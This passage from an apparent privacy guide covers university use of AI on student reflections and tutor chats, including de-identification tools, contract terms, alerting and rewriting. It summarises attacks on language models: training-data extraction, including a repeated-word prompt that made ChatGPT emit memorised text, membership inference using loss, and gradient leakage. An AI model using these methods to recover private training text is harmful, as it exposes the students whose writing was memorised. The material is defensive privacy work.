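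The learners' reflections stay where they are, but the model changes sent to the server are computed from them and can reveal their text. *DAGER* (Petrov and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker who sees the changes from a single training step can sometimes recover the exact text, even for batches of more than a hundred passages. Secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of everyone's changes, makes this much harder, but it doesn't stop the finished model from memorising text.

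The weekly summary has no use for federated learning, since one university holds all the reflections and isn't training anything.

### What a trained model can reveal

If the university or a provider trains a model on the reflections, the model may memorise some passages and repeat them to a later user. For example, if someone types "I fell behind because rowing starts at", it might complete Hanna's sentence. A model that only processes the reflections, without being trained on them, doesn't memorise them.

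Language models have reproduced other people's text from their training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) reports recovering hundreds of such passages from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the passages had appeared in only one training document. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) reports that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever eventually made it produce text from its training data. Requests costing about $200 yielded more than 10,000 memorised passages.

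Those models are old, and the repeated-word trick no longer works in the same form, but the conditions that encourage memorisation haven't changed. Larger models memorise more, and they are more likely to memorise text they are trained on repeatedly. When a university fine-tunes a model on 4,800 reflections, it typically uses each one several times.

#### Working out whose text was in the training data

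Membership inference means working out whether a model trained on a particular text. It relies on the fact that models tend to find familiar text easier to predict. The usual measure is the loss, where *n* is the number of words or word fragments in the text and *p* is the probability that the model gave to each one before seeing it:

loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + ... + ln *p*ₙ)

A lower loss means better predictions. Suppose the original model has a loss of 3.1 on Hanna's reflection, or a typical probability of about 4.5% per word. After the university fine-tunes the model, the loss falls to 1.9, or about 15% per word. The loss falls only to 2.8 on a similar reflection that the university left out of training. The much larger drop for Hanna's text suggests that it was in the training data.

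The attacker needs Hanna's text to do this, but learning that it was in the dataset can reveal something else about her. If the university trained the model only on reflections by students it had referred to counselling, a flatmate with a copy of Hanna's reflection could learn that she had been referred.

Results for large commercial-style models are fairly reassuring. Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that attacks mostly did little better than guessing, partly because these models are trained on an enormous amount of text and process most of it only once or a few times. Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a stronger attack that needed much more computation. It beat guessing, but in practical settings it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

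A small model trained several times on the same 4,800 reflections is much easier to attack. Most published tests use web pages, news or other public text, so there is little direct evidence on student writing. A university that fine-tunes a model on reflections should therefore treat the model as confidential and not share it. A later section covers training methods that formally limit what a model can reveal.

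### How student data and chats have leaked

Memorisation is a subtle risk. The documented leaks have had simpler causes.

| Incident | Date | What leaked | Cause | Free text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerSchool, which makes software for school records | December 2024 | Records of more than 60 million students | A stolen login | Little: mostly fields such as addresses and dates of birth, with some notes |
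| WotNot, a chatbot company | December 2024 | Over 340,000 chat logs | Unprotected cloud storage | Yes, though not from an education service |
| Vancouver Public Schools, Washington State | Reported March 2025 | Nearly 3,500 student documents | A reply to a public records request | Yes, including personal writing |
| ChatGPT | August 2025 | Chats that users had shared by link | Google had indexed the links | Yes, from the general public |

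The PowerSchool breach was by far the largest. The attacker, a 19-year-old college student, demanded about $2.85 million and later received a four-year prison sentence. PowerSchool paid a ransom and was told that the data had been destroyed, but in May 2025 someone used the same data to threaten individual school districts. Some districts' records included notes about pupils' medication or parents whom a court had barred from contact, so even a system that stores no essays can hold sensitive text.

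The Vancouver case is closest to the example course. The district used Gaggle, software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs of danger. When reporters from The Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked for records about the software, the district sent them documents without removing pupils' names, including writing about depression, suicide and sexuality. The reporters also found that anyone with a link could open the software's copies of pupils' writing without a password.

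Tran and colleagues give the dates and figures for the two chatbot incidents, except for one figure from the news site 404 Media, which reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of the shared ChatGPT conversations. The conversations included medical and employment details. A lecturer who sends a colleague a link to a chat about students' reflections could expose those reflections in the same way.

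No one extracted anything from a model in any of these cases. For most courses, deleting spare copies, closing old accounts and checking who can open each folder will probably protect privacy more than worrying about memorisation.

### What the contract should require

A university negotiating with an AI company can borrow terms from the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). The academy, a partnership between the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, trains teachers to use AI. Microsoft signed the standard on 7 September 2026, and Anthropic made its own agreement with the unions in November. The table compares some of the standard's terms with what the example course needs.

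| Subject | What the standard requires | What the course should change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No training on students' text, even after de-identification, except for safety and security | Ask for details of any safety system that would learn from reflections |
| Deletion | Within 180 days of the school's request, with up to 180 days for backups | 30 days, to match the notice |
| Breaches | Notice within 72 hours of a confirmed or reasonably suspected breach | Keep this duty for as long as the company holds any text |
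| Subcontractors | A public list, advance notice of additions, and a right to object and then leave | Name a person at the university who will read the notices |
| Location | Storage only in North America or the EU | One named region, for processing as well as storage |

The standard contradicts itself on how long the breach duty lasts. One clause keeps the duty in force for as long as the company holds the school's data. Another ends it no later than two years after termination, even if the company still has the data. Sparks described the duty as permanent, but only the first clause comes close to supporting that.

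There is also an exception for telemetry, meaning technical data about how people use a product. If the company de-identifies this data so that no one can reasonably link it to a person, it may use the data to improve products, but not to train generative models or profile users. The re-identification tests showed how broad "reasonably" can be, so a contract should list the exact fields that count as telemetry and exclude anything a student wrote.

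#### Which products and customers it covers

The standard applies only to generative AI products designed and marketed mainly for education. It excludes general-purpose office, cloud and development products, even when schools use them. If the course ran a model in Microsoft's cloud, the standard would probably not apply, even though Microsoft signed it and would be handling the text.

Customers also have to be in the United States. The definition covers any "educational entity", which should include a university. But in its fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, Microsoft promises the terms only to school districts. Since 1 November, districts have been able to add them to existing agreements without renegotiating. A university should ask Microsoft in writing whether it can do the same.

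#### How a school can enforce it

A school can enforce the terms only if it adds them to its own agreement. It can then sue for damages, or end the contract if Microsoft commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. The AFT describes this as an agreement "with real teeth".

Enforcement may be slow. The academy can expel a company from the standard, but the company first gets a "reasonable" time to fix the problem, with no fixed deadline. If the company is working diligently on a repair, the academy can't expel it merely because the repair is unfinished. For urgent harm, such as forbidden training, the academy or the school can go straight to court for an order to stop. A company can also leave the standard with 60 days' notice, although terms already in a school's contract still bind it.

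It is also hard for a school to discover a breach, because it cannot look inside a provider's training system. The standard relies instead on independent security audits and, if the academy asks, an annual statement, signed by a senior officer, that no forbidden training took place. These checks are useful, but they protect the text less than not sending it would.

The contract also has to cover what happens to student data if the company fails. AllHere, which built a chatbot called Ed for Los Angeles schools, collapsed in 2024, months after the launch. *Understanding How University Guidelines Address Privacy and Security Issues of Generative AI* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the case because it left people asking what would happen to the student data. A contract should require deletion if the company is sold or closes, and the university should export and delete old text during the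 course rather than wait until the end.

#### What university guidelines leave out

Lecturers often look to their university's AI guidelines before they read any contract. Ng and colleagues collected and analysed guidelines from 43 universities in 12 countries between June and December 2024. They read only documents in English, and nearly all the universities were in the world's top 100, so less wealthy universities may well have had weaker guidance.

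The guidelines commonly mentioned the risk that staff and students might disclose sensitive data, but they were much vaguer about deliberate attacks and technical weaknesses. Guidelines for teaching tended to relate privacy to academic values and classroom practice, while those from IT departments were more likely to explain how to assess, deploy and monitor a tool. A lecturer who reads only the teaching guidelines may therefore learn that privacy matters but not which account to use. Universities have probably revised many of these documents since 2024, but the team should still ask for the IT guidance and the list of approved tools.

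### Who may read the text inside the university

Even a perfect contract doesn't stop a lecturer from reading what a student told the AI tutor, so the team has to decide whether teaching staff see full transcripts, summaries of each student's sessions, or only results for the whole course.

Ma and colleagues tested the middle option with MRDash, the prototype that gives instructors a summary of each tutoring session instead of the chat. They asked six instructors and eight students to explore it for about half an hour and then rate it from 1 to 5.

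| Instructors' ratings | Average | Students' ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves time | 4.67 | Willing to receive summaries | 4.38 |
| Useful | 4.50 | Comfortable with what it shows | 4.25 |
| Acceptable for privacy | 4.17 | Helpful for learning | 4.00 |
| Trustworthy | 4.00 | | |

These ratings are encouraging, but it is easy to read too much into them. The chats came from an earlier class, so the students may have been judging how the dashboard handled other people's chats. The instructors couldn't see the original chats, so their trust in the summaries depended on how plausible the summaries looked. Nobody used the system during a real course, where students might have stopped asking the tutor embarrassing questions.

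Participants disagreed more in their comments than in their scores. One instructor wanted to be able to inspect the details for students at risk. Another suggested letting students choose how much teachers see. One student worried about seeming to ask too many questions and didn't want instructors to know the number. The prototype leaves out the transcript but still shows what this student wanted hidden, because it lists the number of messages in each session and the number of sessions for each named student.

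Students also cared about what instructors would do with the summaries. One warned that using them as evidence of plagiarism could set teachers and students against each other and make students less willing to use AI tools. The prototype flags behavior such as copying and pasting, so an instructor could easily use it to look for plagiarism unless the course rules forbid that.

Summaries can be wrong, which is a reason to open the full transcript of one chat when there is a dispute, but not to leave all 2,500 open all the time. Without the chat, neither the lecturer nor anyone who hears Hanna's complaint can check the claim in a model-generated summary that she "relies on direct answers".

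The weekly summary already shows the lecturer only whole-class results. If a later project needs summaries of individual sessions, students should see their own first and be able to correct them. Opening a transcript should require a written reason and the approval of someone who doesn't teach the student. The system should record every access and tell the student about it, unless telling them would endanger someone.

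### Alerting staff to signs of danger

A student who writes "I don't feel safe at home right now" may hope somebody sees it. According to the course notice, a member of staff checks the reflections every working day. Reading all 400 would take about 13 hours a week, so the university may be able to keep that promise only if software picks which ones to read first.

The argument against doing so begins with false alarms. Suppose 10 of the 4,800 reflections describe real danger. A detector finds 9 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

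0.02 × 4,790 ≈ 96 false alarms

Only 9 of the 105 alerts, or about 9%, would be real. The detector would also miss one student in danger, and staff might be less likely to notice that student because they had stopped reading everything.

Real systems produce many false alarms too. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. The Vancouver investigation found no independent research showing that such monitoring reduces suicide or violence. It also found pupils whose private writing had reached adults they hadn't chosen to tell, including some whose sexuality the alerts revealed.

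The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. In the example, a trained counsellor could read the 105 alerts, about nine a week, in under 20 minutes a week. Most of the 96 students would lose a little privacy to one person with a duty of confidentiality. If the alerts went to the lecturer, the students' parents or the police, the harm could be much greater than the benefit.

Alerts are therefore easiest to justify when they go to one trained counsellor, who reads the passage and decides whether to contact the student. The software should run on the university's own computer. It should check the original reflections on the learning platform, because the counsellor needs to know who wrote them. It should not keep scores for students it doesn't flag, and the counsellor should delete false alarms promptly.

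This conflicts with the question on the consent form, "May an AI model read this reflection?" Students who leave the box unticked have reason to feel deceived if the safety software reads their reflections anyway. The university could check only the ticked reflections, but a student in danger may be especially unwilling to share. It would be more honest to check them all and say so above the box, naming the counsellor's team and explaining that this check is separate from the weekly summary. Some students will then write less about their lives, and the form should give them a phone number that works at night, when no one is reading the alerts.

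## Removing names and other identifiers from the text

The impact assessment left one rating blank, for the risk that a name or revealing detail reaches the provider. To fill it in, the team must choose software that finds identifiers, decide what to replace them with, and measure how many the software misses. The software should run on the university's computer, because sending reflections to an outside company for cleaning would disclose the names the team wants to remove.

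### Pattern rules and class lists

The simplest method is a pattern rule, which describes the format of an identifier. A rule that matches eight digits in a row would catch Hanna's student number, 20418837. Email addresses are just as easy to match, since they all have an @ sign followed by a domain name. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares four detectors, each set to flag no more than 0.25% of ordinary chatbot text. All four found more than 99% of email addresses.

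Rules do worse when a text's format alone doesn't show whether it is personal. In *PIILO* (2023), Holmes, Crossley and colleagues tried a rule for web addresses on forum posts from a university computer science course. It found 89% of the personal addresses, such as links to a student's own page, but only 24% of what it flagged was personal. The rest included links to Wikipedia articles and the file name "main.py".

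Names don't follow a fixed pattern, but the teaching team can search the text for the names on its list of the 400 students. *De-Identifying Student Personally Identifying Information with GPT-4* (Singhal, Zambrano and colleagues) describes an earlier test of this method on a master's course. The class list alone had a recall of 0.52 and a precision of 0.88. Combining it with pattern rules raised recall to 0.91 but cut precision to 0.55. A class list misses nicknames, misspellings, and the names of relatives or hospital patients.

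### General name-finders

General name-finders use the surrounding words to label people, places and organisations. spaCy, a free language toolkit, uses this method, and Microsoft's Presidio combines it with pattern rules. Both run on an ordinary laptop, so many teams will try them first.

These tools were trained mostly on news-like text, where names have capital letters and sentences have punctuation. Students often type without either. The tutoring platform's own system, a customised version of Presidio, had missed all 159 names that Zhou and colleagues found in 1,000 maths tutoring sessions. In their invented examples, Presidio found the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and in "Hi Alex," but not when the comma was missing.

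Presidio also finds some students' names less reliably than others'. In *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data*, Ji, Shen and colleagues tested it on student writing from an online design course. They estimated each name's origin from the surname, which is a crude method. Presidio found 91% of the names they linked to the Americas but only 76% of those they linked to Africa. A team that checked only average recall could unknowingly expose its African students more than others.

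#### Riemann and the fractions

Name-finding tools also remove a lot of text that isn't personal. In text from the design course, the better of two Presidio versions correctly found 2,421 identifiers but wrongly flagged 9,153 other items.

Coursework makes identifiers harder to remove because it contains many names that don't belong to anyone in the class. "Riemann" should stay in "I don't understand Riemann sums" but should be removed from "Hi, I'm Maria Riemann." Word problems also contain invented people, and numbers can look like identifiers, such as the fraction 4/12, which can be mistaken for a date.

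Zhou and colleagues judged that about 65% of the tutoring platform's messages with redactions had at least one wrong redaction. In one calculation, 9351 / 7 = 1335.8571, the system apparently mistook the decimals for a US driving licence number.

Zhou and colleagues turned these sessions into MathEd-PII, a public dataset for testing detectors. The platform couldn't share the original text, so they had an LLM judge from the surrounding messages whether each redaction had hidden personal information. The LLM restored mathematics that had been redacted by mistake and filled the correct redactions with invented details. Three researchers checked its work on 100 sessions and revised its instructions before running it on all 1,000.

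On MathEd-PII, Presidio had a recall of 0.75, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.379. It wrongly flagged 3,386 pieces of text as dates in a dataset with only a handful of real ones. If the course team used it on the reflections, it might remove the names of topics, and the lecturer would learn that many students were confused but not what confused them.

### Models trained on labelled student text

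An encoder is a model that can label each word in a text instead of writing new text. To train one to detect identifiers, people mark them in a sample of student writing, and the encoder learns from those labels.

PIILO was an early example of this for education. Holmes and colleagues trained it on essays from an online course and tested it on other essays from the same course. It found 84% of the words in students' names, compared with 69% for spaCy. On the computer science forum, however, PIILO found 70% and spaCy found 84%.

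The study suggests that PIILO missed names in forum posts because it had learned from essays, where names appear differently. Essay writers gave their own names in phrases like "My name is", and names in the third person usually belonged to authors or lecturers. Forum users greeted people by first name, as in "Hi Tiziana". PIILO found 91% of full names in the posts but only 54% of first names that appeared alone. A detector that works well on a course's reflections could therefore fail on its forum.

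Encoders perform much better on text that closely resembles their training text. To prepare their public dataset, Kizilcec and colleagues trained two encoders, DeBERTa and ModernBERT, on 1,105 tutoring transcripts. Together, the encoders had a recall of 0.977 and a precision of 0.912 on 100 new transcripts.

Few universities have that many labelled transcripts. A ready-made alternative is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small detector that anyone can download and run. OpenAI (2026) expects it to be most useful as one component of a larger privacy workflow, and Uppala's (2026) independent tests on 32 datasets support using it that way. In English customer-support messages, its F1 was 0.98 for email addresses but 0.39 for people's names. Its F1 for names in Ukrainian and Farsi text was below 0.05.

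Uppala also trained an ordinary encoder on increasing numbers of examples. It outperformed Privacy Filter after about 500 examples in English, or 100 in French, German or Spanish. The real numbers may be higher, because the encoder got credit for selecting any part of an identifier, while Privacy Filter had to select exactly the right characters. The examples were also mostly synthetic. Still, labelling a few hundred passages is realistic for a university.

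### Asking an LLM to find the names

An LLM can look for identifiers without training examples. In 2024, Singhal and colleagues asked GPT-4 to redact 3,505 forum posts from nine online courses. Its recall was 0.958, but its precision was only 0.526, so almost half of what it removed was not an identifier. Telling it to keep public figures' names made both numbers worse. GPT-4 also corrected students' grammar, sometimes even after the researchers told it to leave every other word unchanged.

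Ji and colleagues avoided most of this rewriting by having GPT-4o-mini put markers around identifiers. With three examples in the prompt, the model found 78% of the identifiers in the design course's writing and 99% of the names in a set of language-teaching chats. Training it on the design course's writing raised its recall there to 96%. The trained model found only 79% of the names in the chats, but further training on ten chats raised this to 99%. The result is encouraging for a small team, although the names in the chats were artificial and the training took place on OpenAI's servers.

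Zhou and colleagues tested newer models on MathEd-PII using a basic prompt, one that warned the model about mathematical content, and one that told it which messages were mathematical. A separate program had identified those messages by their density of maths words and expressions. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest F1.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 (95% confidence interval) |
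|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.254 | 0.747 | 0.379 (0.344–0.415) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, basic prompt | 0.887 | 0.760 | 0.818 (0.781–0.851) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, warned about maths | 0.869 | 0.735 | 0.796 (0.756–0.835) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, told which messages are maths | 0.888 | 0.764 | 0.821 (0.788–0.851) |

Zhou and colleagues credit prompts that take account of the mathematics for the improvement over Presidio. But the basic prompt achieved almost all of that improvement, so the choice of model seems to matter far more than the extra instructions.

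F1 also more than doubled, while recall hardly changed. Gemini left much more of the mathematics intact, which helps researchers, but it still missed almost a quarter of the identifiers. Its true recall could be even lower, because an LLM helped to decide which items in the dataset were identifiers, and any it overlooked don't count as misses.

### Collecting candidates, then deciding

Finding every possible name and deciding which ones are private are different tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a system, called a cascade, that does them in turn:

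1. Two encoders mark anything that might be an identifier. The system keeps every candidate that either encoder marks, even if most are harmless.
2. Pattern rules find email addresses, phone numbers and similar details, which the system redacts without further checks.
3. An LLM examines each of the encoders' candidates along with the surrounding dialogue and the speaker's role, and answers "redact" or "keep". Its instructions are to redact when in doubt, but to keep people in word problems, as in "Jordan has 15 apples".

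The best version used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, as the reviewer. The whole system ran on one high-end laptop.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 200 new dialogues, half from a platform with short tutoring sessions and half from one with long lessons. An identifier counted as found if the software selected any part of it, so removing "Maria" and leaving "Riemann" would count as a success. Because this rule could hide leaks, the team checked all of the best cascade's matches and found that none had left part of an identifier visible. The macro F1 in the table is the average of the two platforms' F1 scores.

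| Method | Recall, short sessions | Recall, long lessons | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.824 | 0.906 | 0.354 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole dialogue at once | 0.770 | 0.389 | 0.706 |
| Gemma 31B, trained, whole dialogue at once | 0.891 | 0.474 | 0.767 |
| Encoders and rules, without a reviewer | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.875 |
| Cascade with Gemma 31B | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.958 |

The encoders and rules found nearly all the identifiers by themselves, so the reviewer mainly helped by rejecting false alarms. It can't have found extra identifiers, because it only receives candidates that the encoders have already marked. The small rise in recall for short sessions amounts to one or two identifiers and probably reflects a difference in counting.

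The comparison with Gemini, a commercial model, is not entirely fair because the encoders had trained on 1,105 dialogues from the same two platforms, while Gemini had no examples and had to list every identifier in a whole lesson in one answer. Long dialogues seem to make this much harder. A smaller Gemma model's average recall on the same task fell from 0.54 in the shortest dialogues to 0.11 in the longest. The results are therefore better evidence for splitting up the task than for avoiding commercial models. A team that uses a single LLM should give it a few messages at a time.

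#### When a student shares a name with the coursework

Zhang and colleagues separately tested the systems on their 130 hand-picked dialogues, which mix students' real names with names from maths. The cascade with the 31B reviewer had a macro F1 of 0.932, compared with 0.873 for Gemini and 0.753 for a cascade with a smaller, 4B reviewer. They concluded that the 31B reviewer was by far the most robust. Judged by recall, a different system may be the better choice for anyone whose priority is privacy.

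| Reviewer | Recall, short sessions | Recall, long lessons | Precision, short sessions | Precision, long lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 31B | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.899 | 0.994 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.974 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.872 |

In short sessions, the larger reviewer left in about 11% of the real identifiers and the smaller one about 3%. The smaller one did this by also removing many names that were part of the maths. Researchers publishing a dataset about maths teaching might accept the larger reviewer's extra leaks, but a team sending reflections to a provider should probably use the smaller reviewer or none.

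Ji and colleagues had a similar problem when they added a reviewer to their trained model. Precision rose from 0.60 to 0.89, but recall fell from 0.96 to 0.80. The reviewer rejected most of the real phone numbers, which shows why the cascade's reviewer can't overrule the pattern rules.

Speed is not a serious obstacle. At the published rates, the larger reviewer would process the course's 2,500 tutor chats in about eight hours and the smaller one in about two. Labelling enough text to train the encoders would take much longer.

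### What to put in place of a name

Once the software finds an identifier, it can delete the identifier or replace it with a category tag or a realistic false detail, called a surrogate. The table shows Hanna's sentence after the software has found her name and student number but missed her home town.

| Method | What the provider receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "I'm, and I fell behind because rowing starts at five and I go home to Millbrook every weekend..." |
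| Category tags | "I'm NAME, STUDENT NUMBER, and I fell behind because rowing starts at five and I go home to Millbrook every weekend..." |
| Surrogates | "I'm Clara Vogt, 31760452, and I fell behind because rowing starts at five and I go home to Millbrook every weekend..." |

Replacing identifiers with realistic surrogates, such as the made-up name "Clara Vogt", helps to hide any that were missed. A reader who finds "Millbrook" in the text can't tell whether it is real or another surrogate, whereas it would clearly be real if the other identifiers had been deleted or replaced with tags. Researchers call this use of surrogates "hiding in plain sight".

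Holmes and colleagues ran PIILO on 460 forum posts and asked two reviewers to pick out any real names it had missed. Of the 138 student identities still in the posts, one reviewer found 30 and the other 17. Both also mistook more than ten surrogates for real names. Ji and colleagues cite a similar test on medical records, in which readers found about 27% of the leaked identifiers, and 63% of the details they flagged were not leaks.

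The readers in these tests had to guess which names were real, but a classmate would already know that "Hanna Brandt" is. The team could make leaks less obvious by choosing surrogates from the class list, but then the post about Tom's drinking might appear to be about another real student. If the team avoids names on the list, anyone with the list will know that "Hanna Brandt" is real. The provider doesn't have the list, so names from outside the class are the better choice for text sent to the provider.

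#### Mistakes that surrogates hide

Surrogates can also hide the software's mistakes from analysts. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, Presidio flagged Jesus Christ as a private individual, so Nazareth became "the home town of Elias Carson". A category tag would at least have shown that a name had been removed.

In some text, replacing a name that isn't private does little harm. Changing "Casey has 15 apples" to "Jordan has 15 apples", for example, leaves the arithmetic the same. Zent, Smith and Woodhead (2025), in *PIIvot*, used this to simplify detection in maths tutoring dialogues. Their encoder's task was to find all names, real or fictional, rather than only private ones. Its precision and recall were both 0.984. The method would be less suitable for a history course, where an essay about Napoleon needs to keep his name.

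Zent and colleagues advise against publishing the detector or its labels with the data. Someone could run the detector on the published text and look for names it doesn't flag, which are likely to be real names it missed the first time.

#### Using the same surrogate every time

Analysts usually want each person to keep the same replacement name so that they can follow who is speaking. The software in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) gives every mention of a name the same replacement, regardless of capitalization. Zent and colleagues had an LLM choose replacements for a whole dialogue at once and told it to preserve each person's gender and ethnic background. Preserving these traits keeps the text coherent but also leaves information about the student in it.

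Replacing a name with the same surrogate every time can make a missed name easier to spot. If a student's account contains nineteen mentions of "Clara" and one of "Hanna", a reader may guess that Hanna is the real name. Ji and colleagues describe a system that varies the surrogates for each name. When software missed 5% of identifiers, varying them reduced the share of documents with a leak from 94.2% to 57.7%. The course team doesn't need to follow individuals in the weekly summary, so it can vary its surrogates too.

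### How many conversations still leak

A recall of 0.977 sounds almost perfect, but a conversation is clean only if the software catches every identifier in it. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the long lessons averaged about 14 turns with PII. If each turn has one identifier and the misses are independent, the chance that a conversation comes out clean is:

0.977¹⁴ ≈ 0.72

About 28% of conversations, or roughly 700 of the course's 2,500 tutor chats, would therefore still leak identifying information. The short sessions averaged only 1.65 such turns, which makes a large difference.

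| Recall | Leaking chats out of 2,500, if they resemble long lessons | Leaking chats out of 2,500, if they resemble short sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,930 | 400 |
| 0.95 | 1,280 | 200 |
| 0.977 | 700 | 95 |
| 0.99 | 330 | 40 |
| 0.999 | 35 | 4 |

The AI tutor chats are probably closer to the short sessions. Using an average also overstates the number of chats that would leak identifiers, because some contain none. But if the chats resembled long lessons, the software would need a recall of about 0.996 to leave 95% of them free of identifiers.

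Reflections may contain even fewer names. Annotators found 1,155 student names in the 5,797 essays that Holmes and colleagues used for PIILO, or about one for every five essays. At that rate, the course's 4,800 reflections would contain about 960 student names, and software with a recall of 0.977 would miss about 22 of them over the term. These estimates don't include relatives' names or home towns.

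#### When misses cluster

Misses are not independent, because software that overlooks "hanna" once is likely to overlook it again. In one of Zhang and colleagues' dialogues, an encoder missed 10 of 56 mentions of "Isaac". PIILO missed 20 of 36 mentions of one active forum user, and it left twelve people's full names in a single post. Both reviewers who looked for real names found all twelve.

Clustered misses expose PII in fewer conversations than the same number of independent misses, but they expose the same students repeatedly. If the 2,500 chats resembled long lessons, there would be about 35,000 turns with PII, and the software would miss about 800. If the misses were independent, they would affect roughly 700 chats. If they came in groups of five, they would affect only 160. The students exposed repeatedly might be those who never use capital letters, or whose names were rare in the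 training text. Surrogates would also protect them less, because one of PIILO's reviewers found real names partly by noticing which ones kept recurring.

A simple fix for some of these clusters is to search the rest of a student's text for any name the software has already found there, ignoring capitals. This would probably have caught the ten missed mentions of Isaac. Names that are also ordinary words, such as Will and Mark, need a more careful rule.

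### Testing the software on the course's own text

PIILO's results show that a detector's published recall may not hold for another kind of writing. The team therefore needs to test its software on the course's reflections before sending any to the provider.

1. **Write down what counts as an identifier.** The list should include nicknames, usernames, relatives, staff and home towns, as well as full names and student numbers. The team should also set a pass mark before it sees any results.

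2. **Label a random sample by hand.** Two tutors who already have access to the reflections each mark the identifiers in the same 600, which takes about 20 hours per person. They then compare their labels. One set of labels isn't enough, because people miss names too. The human reviewers in Singhal and colleagues' study redacted 2,134 words but missed another 45, or about 2%, which the researchers noticed only by comparing their work with GPT-4's. The tutors should therefore check the software's apparent false alarms as well.

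3. **Put every student's name into invented sentences.** A program can insert the 400 names into ten made-up messages each, such as "hey hanna did u get question 3". This produces 4,000 tests without anyone reading student text, and shows which students' names the software repeatedly misses. The team should also add harder cases like those in the table.

| What to test | Invented example |
|---|---|
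| Lower case, no punctuation | "thanks hanna that helped" |
| Nicknames and misspellings | "Hanni and Hana did the slides" |
| Names that are also words | "Grace said to ask Will" |
| Names from many languages | "Nkechi, Đorđe and Thị Lan were in my group" |
| Joined or separated letters | "hannabrandt" and "H a n n a" |
| Names shared with the coursework | "Maria Riemann explained Riemann sums" |

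4. **Run the software and count the misses in three ways.** The team needs the share of identifiers missed, the share of reflections with at least one miss, and the number of students affected. If part of a name remains visible, it counts as a miss. Results for names, towns and student numbers should be separate, as should results for names from different parts of the world.

5. **Work out how uncertain the result is.** Suppose the 600 reflections contain 120 names and the software misses three. Its recall is 0.975, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.93 to 0.995. In the full set of 4,800 reflections, that would mean about 24 missed names, but there could be as few as 5 or nearly 70. Clustered misses would make the range wider.

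6. **Fix the failures and test again.** The team can add nicknames to the class list, search for repeated names or train an encoder on the labelled reflections. The next test needs reflections that played no part in these changes, or the software will look better than it is.

The team can use these numbers to rate the risk that a name reaches the provider. If it expects about 24 missed names over a term, mostly first names, and the provider deletes the text within 30 days, "low" would be a reasonable rating. The team can also make the consent notice more precise by adding that the software missed 3 of 120 names in a test. But the assessment's rating also covers revealing details, such as "rowing starts at five", which every detector described here would miss.

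## Rewriting, synthetic data and differential privacy

Even after the team removes names, how Hanna writes and what she describes could still identify her. The team can disguise her writing style by rewriting the text. To hide what she describes, it has to blur the details or report only totals. Both approaches make the data less useful, and how much less depends on what the analyst wanted the text for.

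### Rewriting posts to disguise the writer

Li and colleagues ran their authorship attacks on university and Stanford forum posts to test a rewriting method they call SEAMS. They wanted to share realistic student posts with other researchers, and ethics boards often forbid the release of students' own words even without names. SEAMS turns each real post into one new post. Suppose Hanna writes this in the course forum:

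> hey sorry if this is dumb but why do we divide by n-1?? rowing starts at five so i slept thru the lecture lol

1. A small language model reduces the post to bullet points that keep the content and drop the style, such as "asks why the formula divides by n − 1" and "missed the lecture because rowing starts at five".
2. Another model makes a template of the post's structure. It replaces the academic content with labels, as in "hey sorry if this is dumb but [question]??", and leaves the other wording alone.
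3. A program has already sorted all the posts into groups by writing style. From Hanna's group, SEAMS takes the 20 posts most similar to hers and divides them into five sets, keeping all of any one student's posts in the same set.
4. A larger model writes five new versions of Hanna's post. They share the bullet points and the template, but each imitates a different set of examples, so no other student's style can influence more than one version.
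5. A program converts the style of each version into a list of numbers, averages the five lists and adds a little random noise. SEAMS keeps the version closest to this noisy average.

The table shows how well the strongest attack worked before and after rewriting, measured by the ratio to chance from the earlier authorship tests. Style similarity runs up to 1, and a value near 0 means the rewrite's style is nothing like the original's. To measure usefulness, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on the rewrites and calculated how many points, out of 100, these classifiers lost compared with ones trained on the real posts. The university task was to judge the level of thinking in a question, and the Stanford task was to judge how confused the writer was.

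| Posts | Attack ratio, university | Attack ratio, Stanford | Style similarity, university | Points lost, university | Points lost, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 200 | | | |
| SEAMS | 35 | 88 | 0.85 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Bullet points and template only | 22 | 81 | 0.08 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| DP-Prompt, a plain paraphrase | 21 | 54 | −0.07 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

SEAMS roughly halved the attack's success and barely reduced the classifiers' performance. The ratios are still far above 1, so the text retains a lot that could identify its author. One reason may be that the template copies phrases like "sorry if this is dumb" from the original into the rewrite.

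Most of the method's protection apparently comes from having a model rewrite the post at all, and the more elaborate steps seem to add little. When Li and colleagues removed the noise from the last step, protection didn't measurably change. Writing a single version from all 20 examples gave ratios of 35 and 95, close to the full method's 35 and 88.

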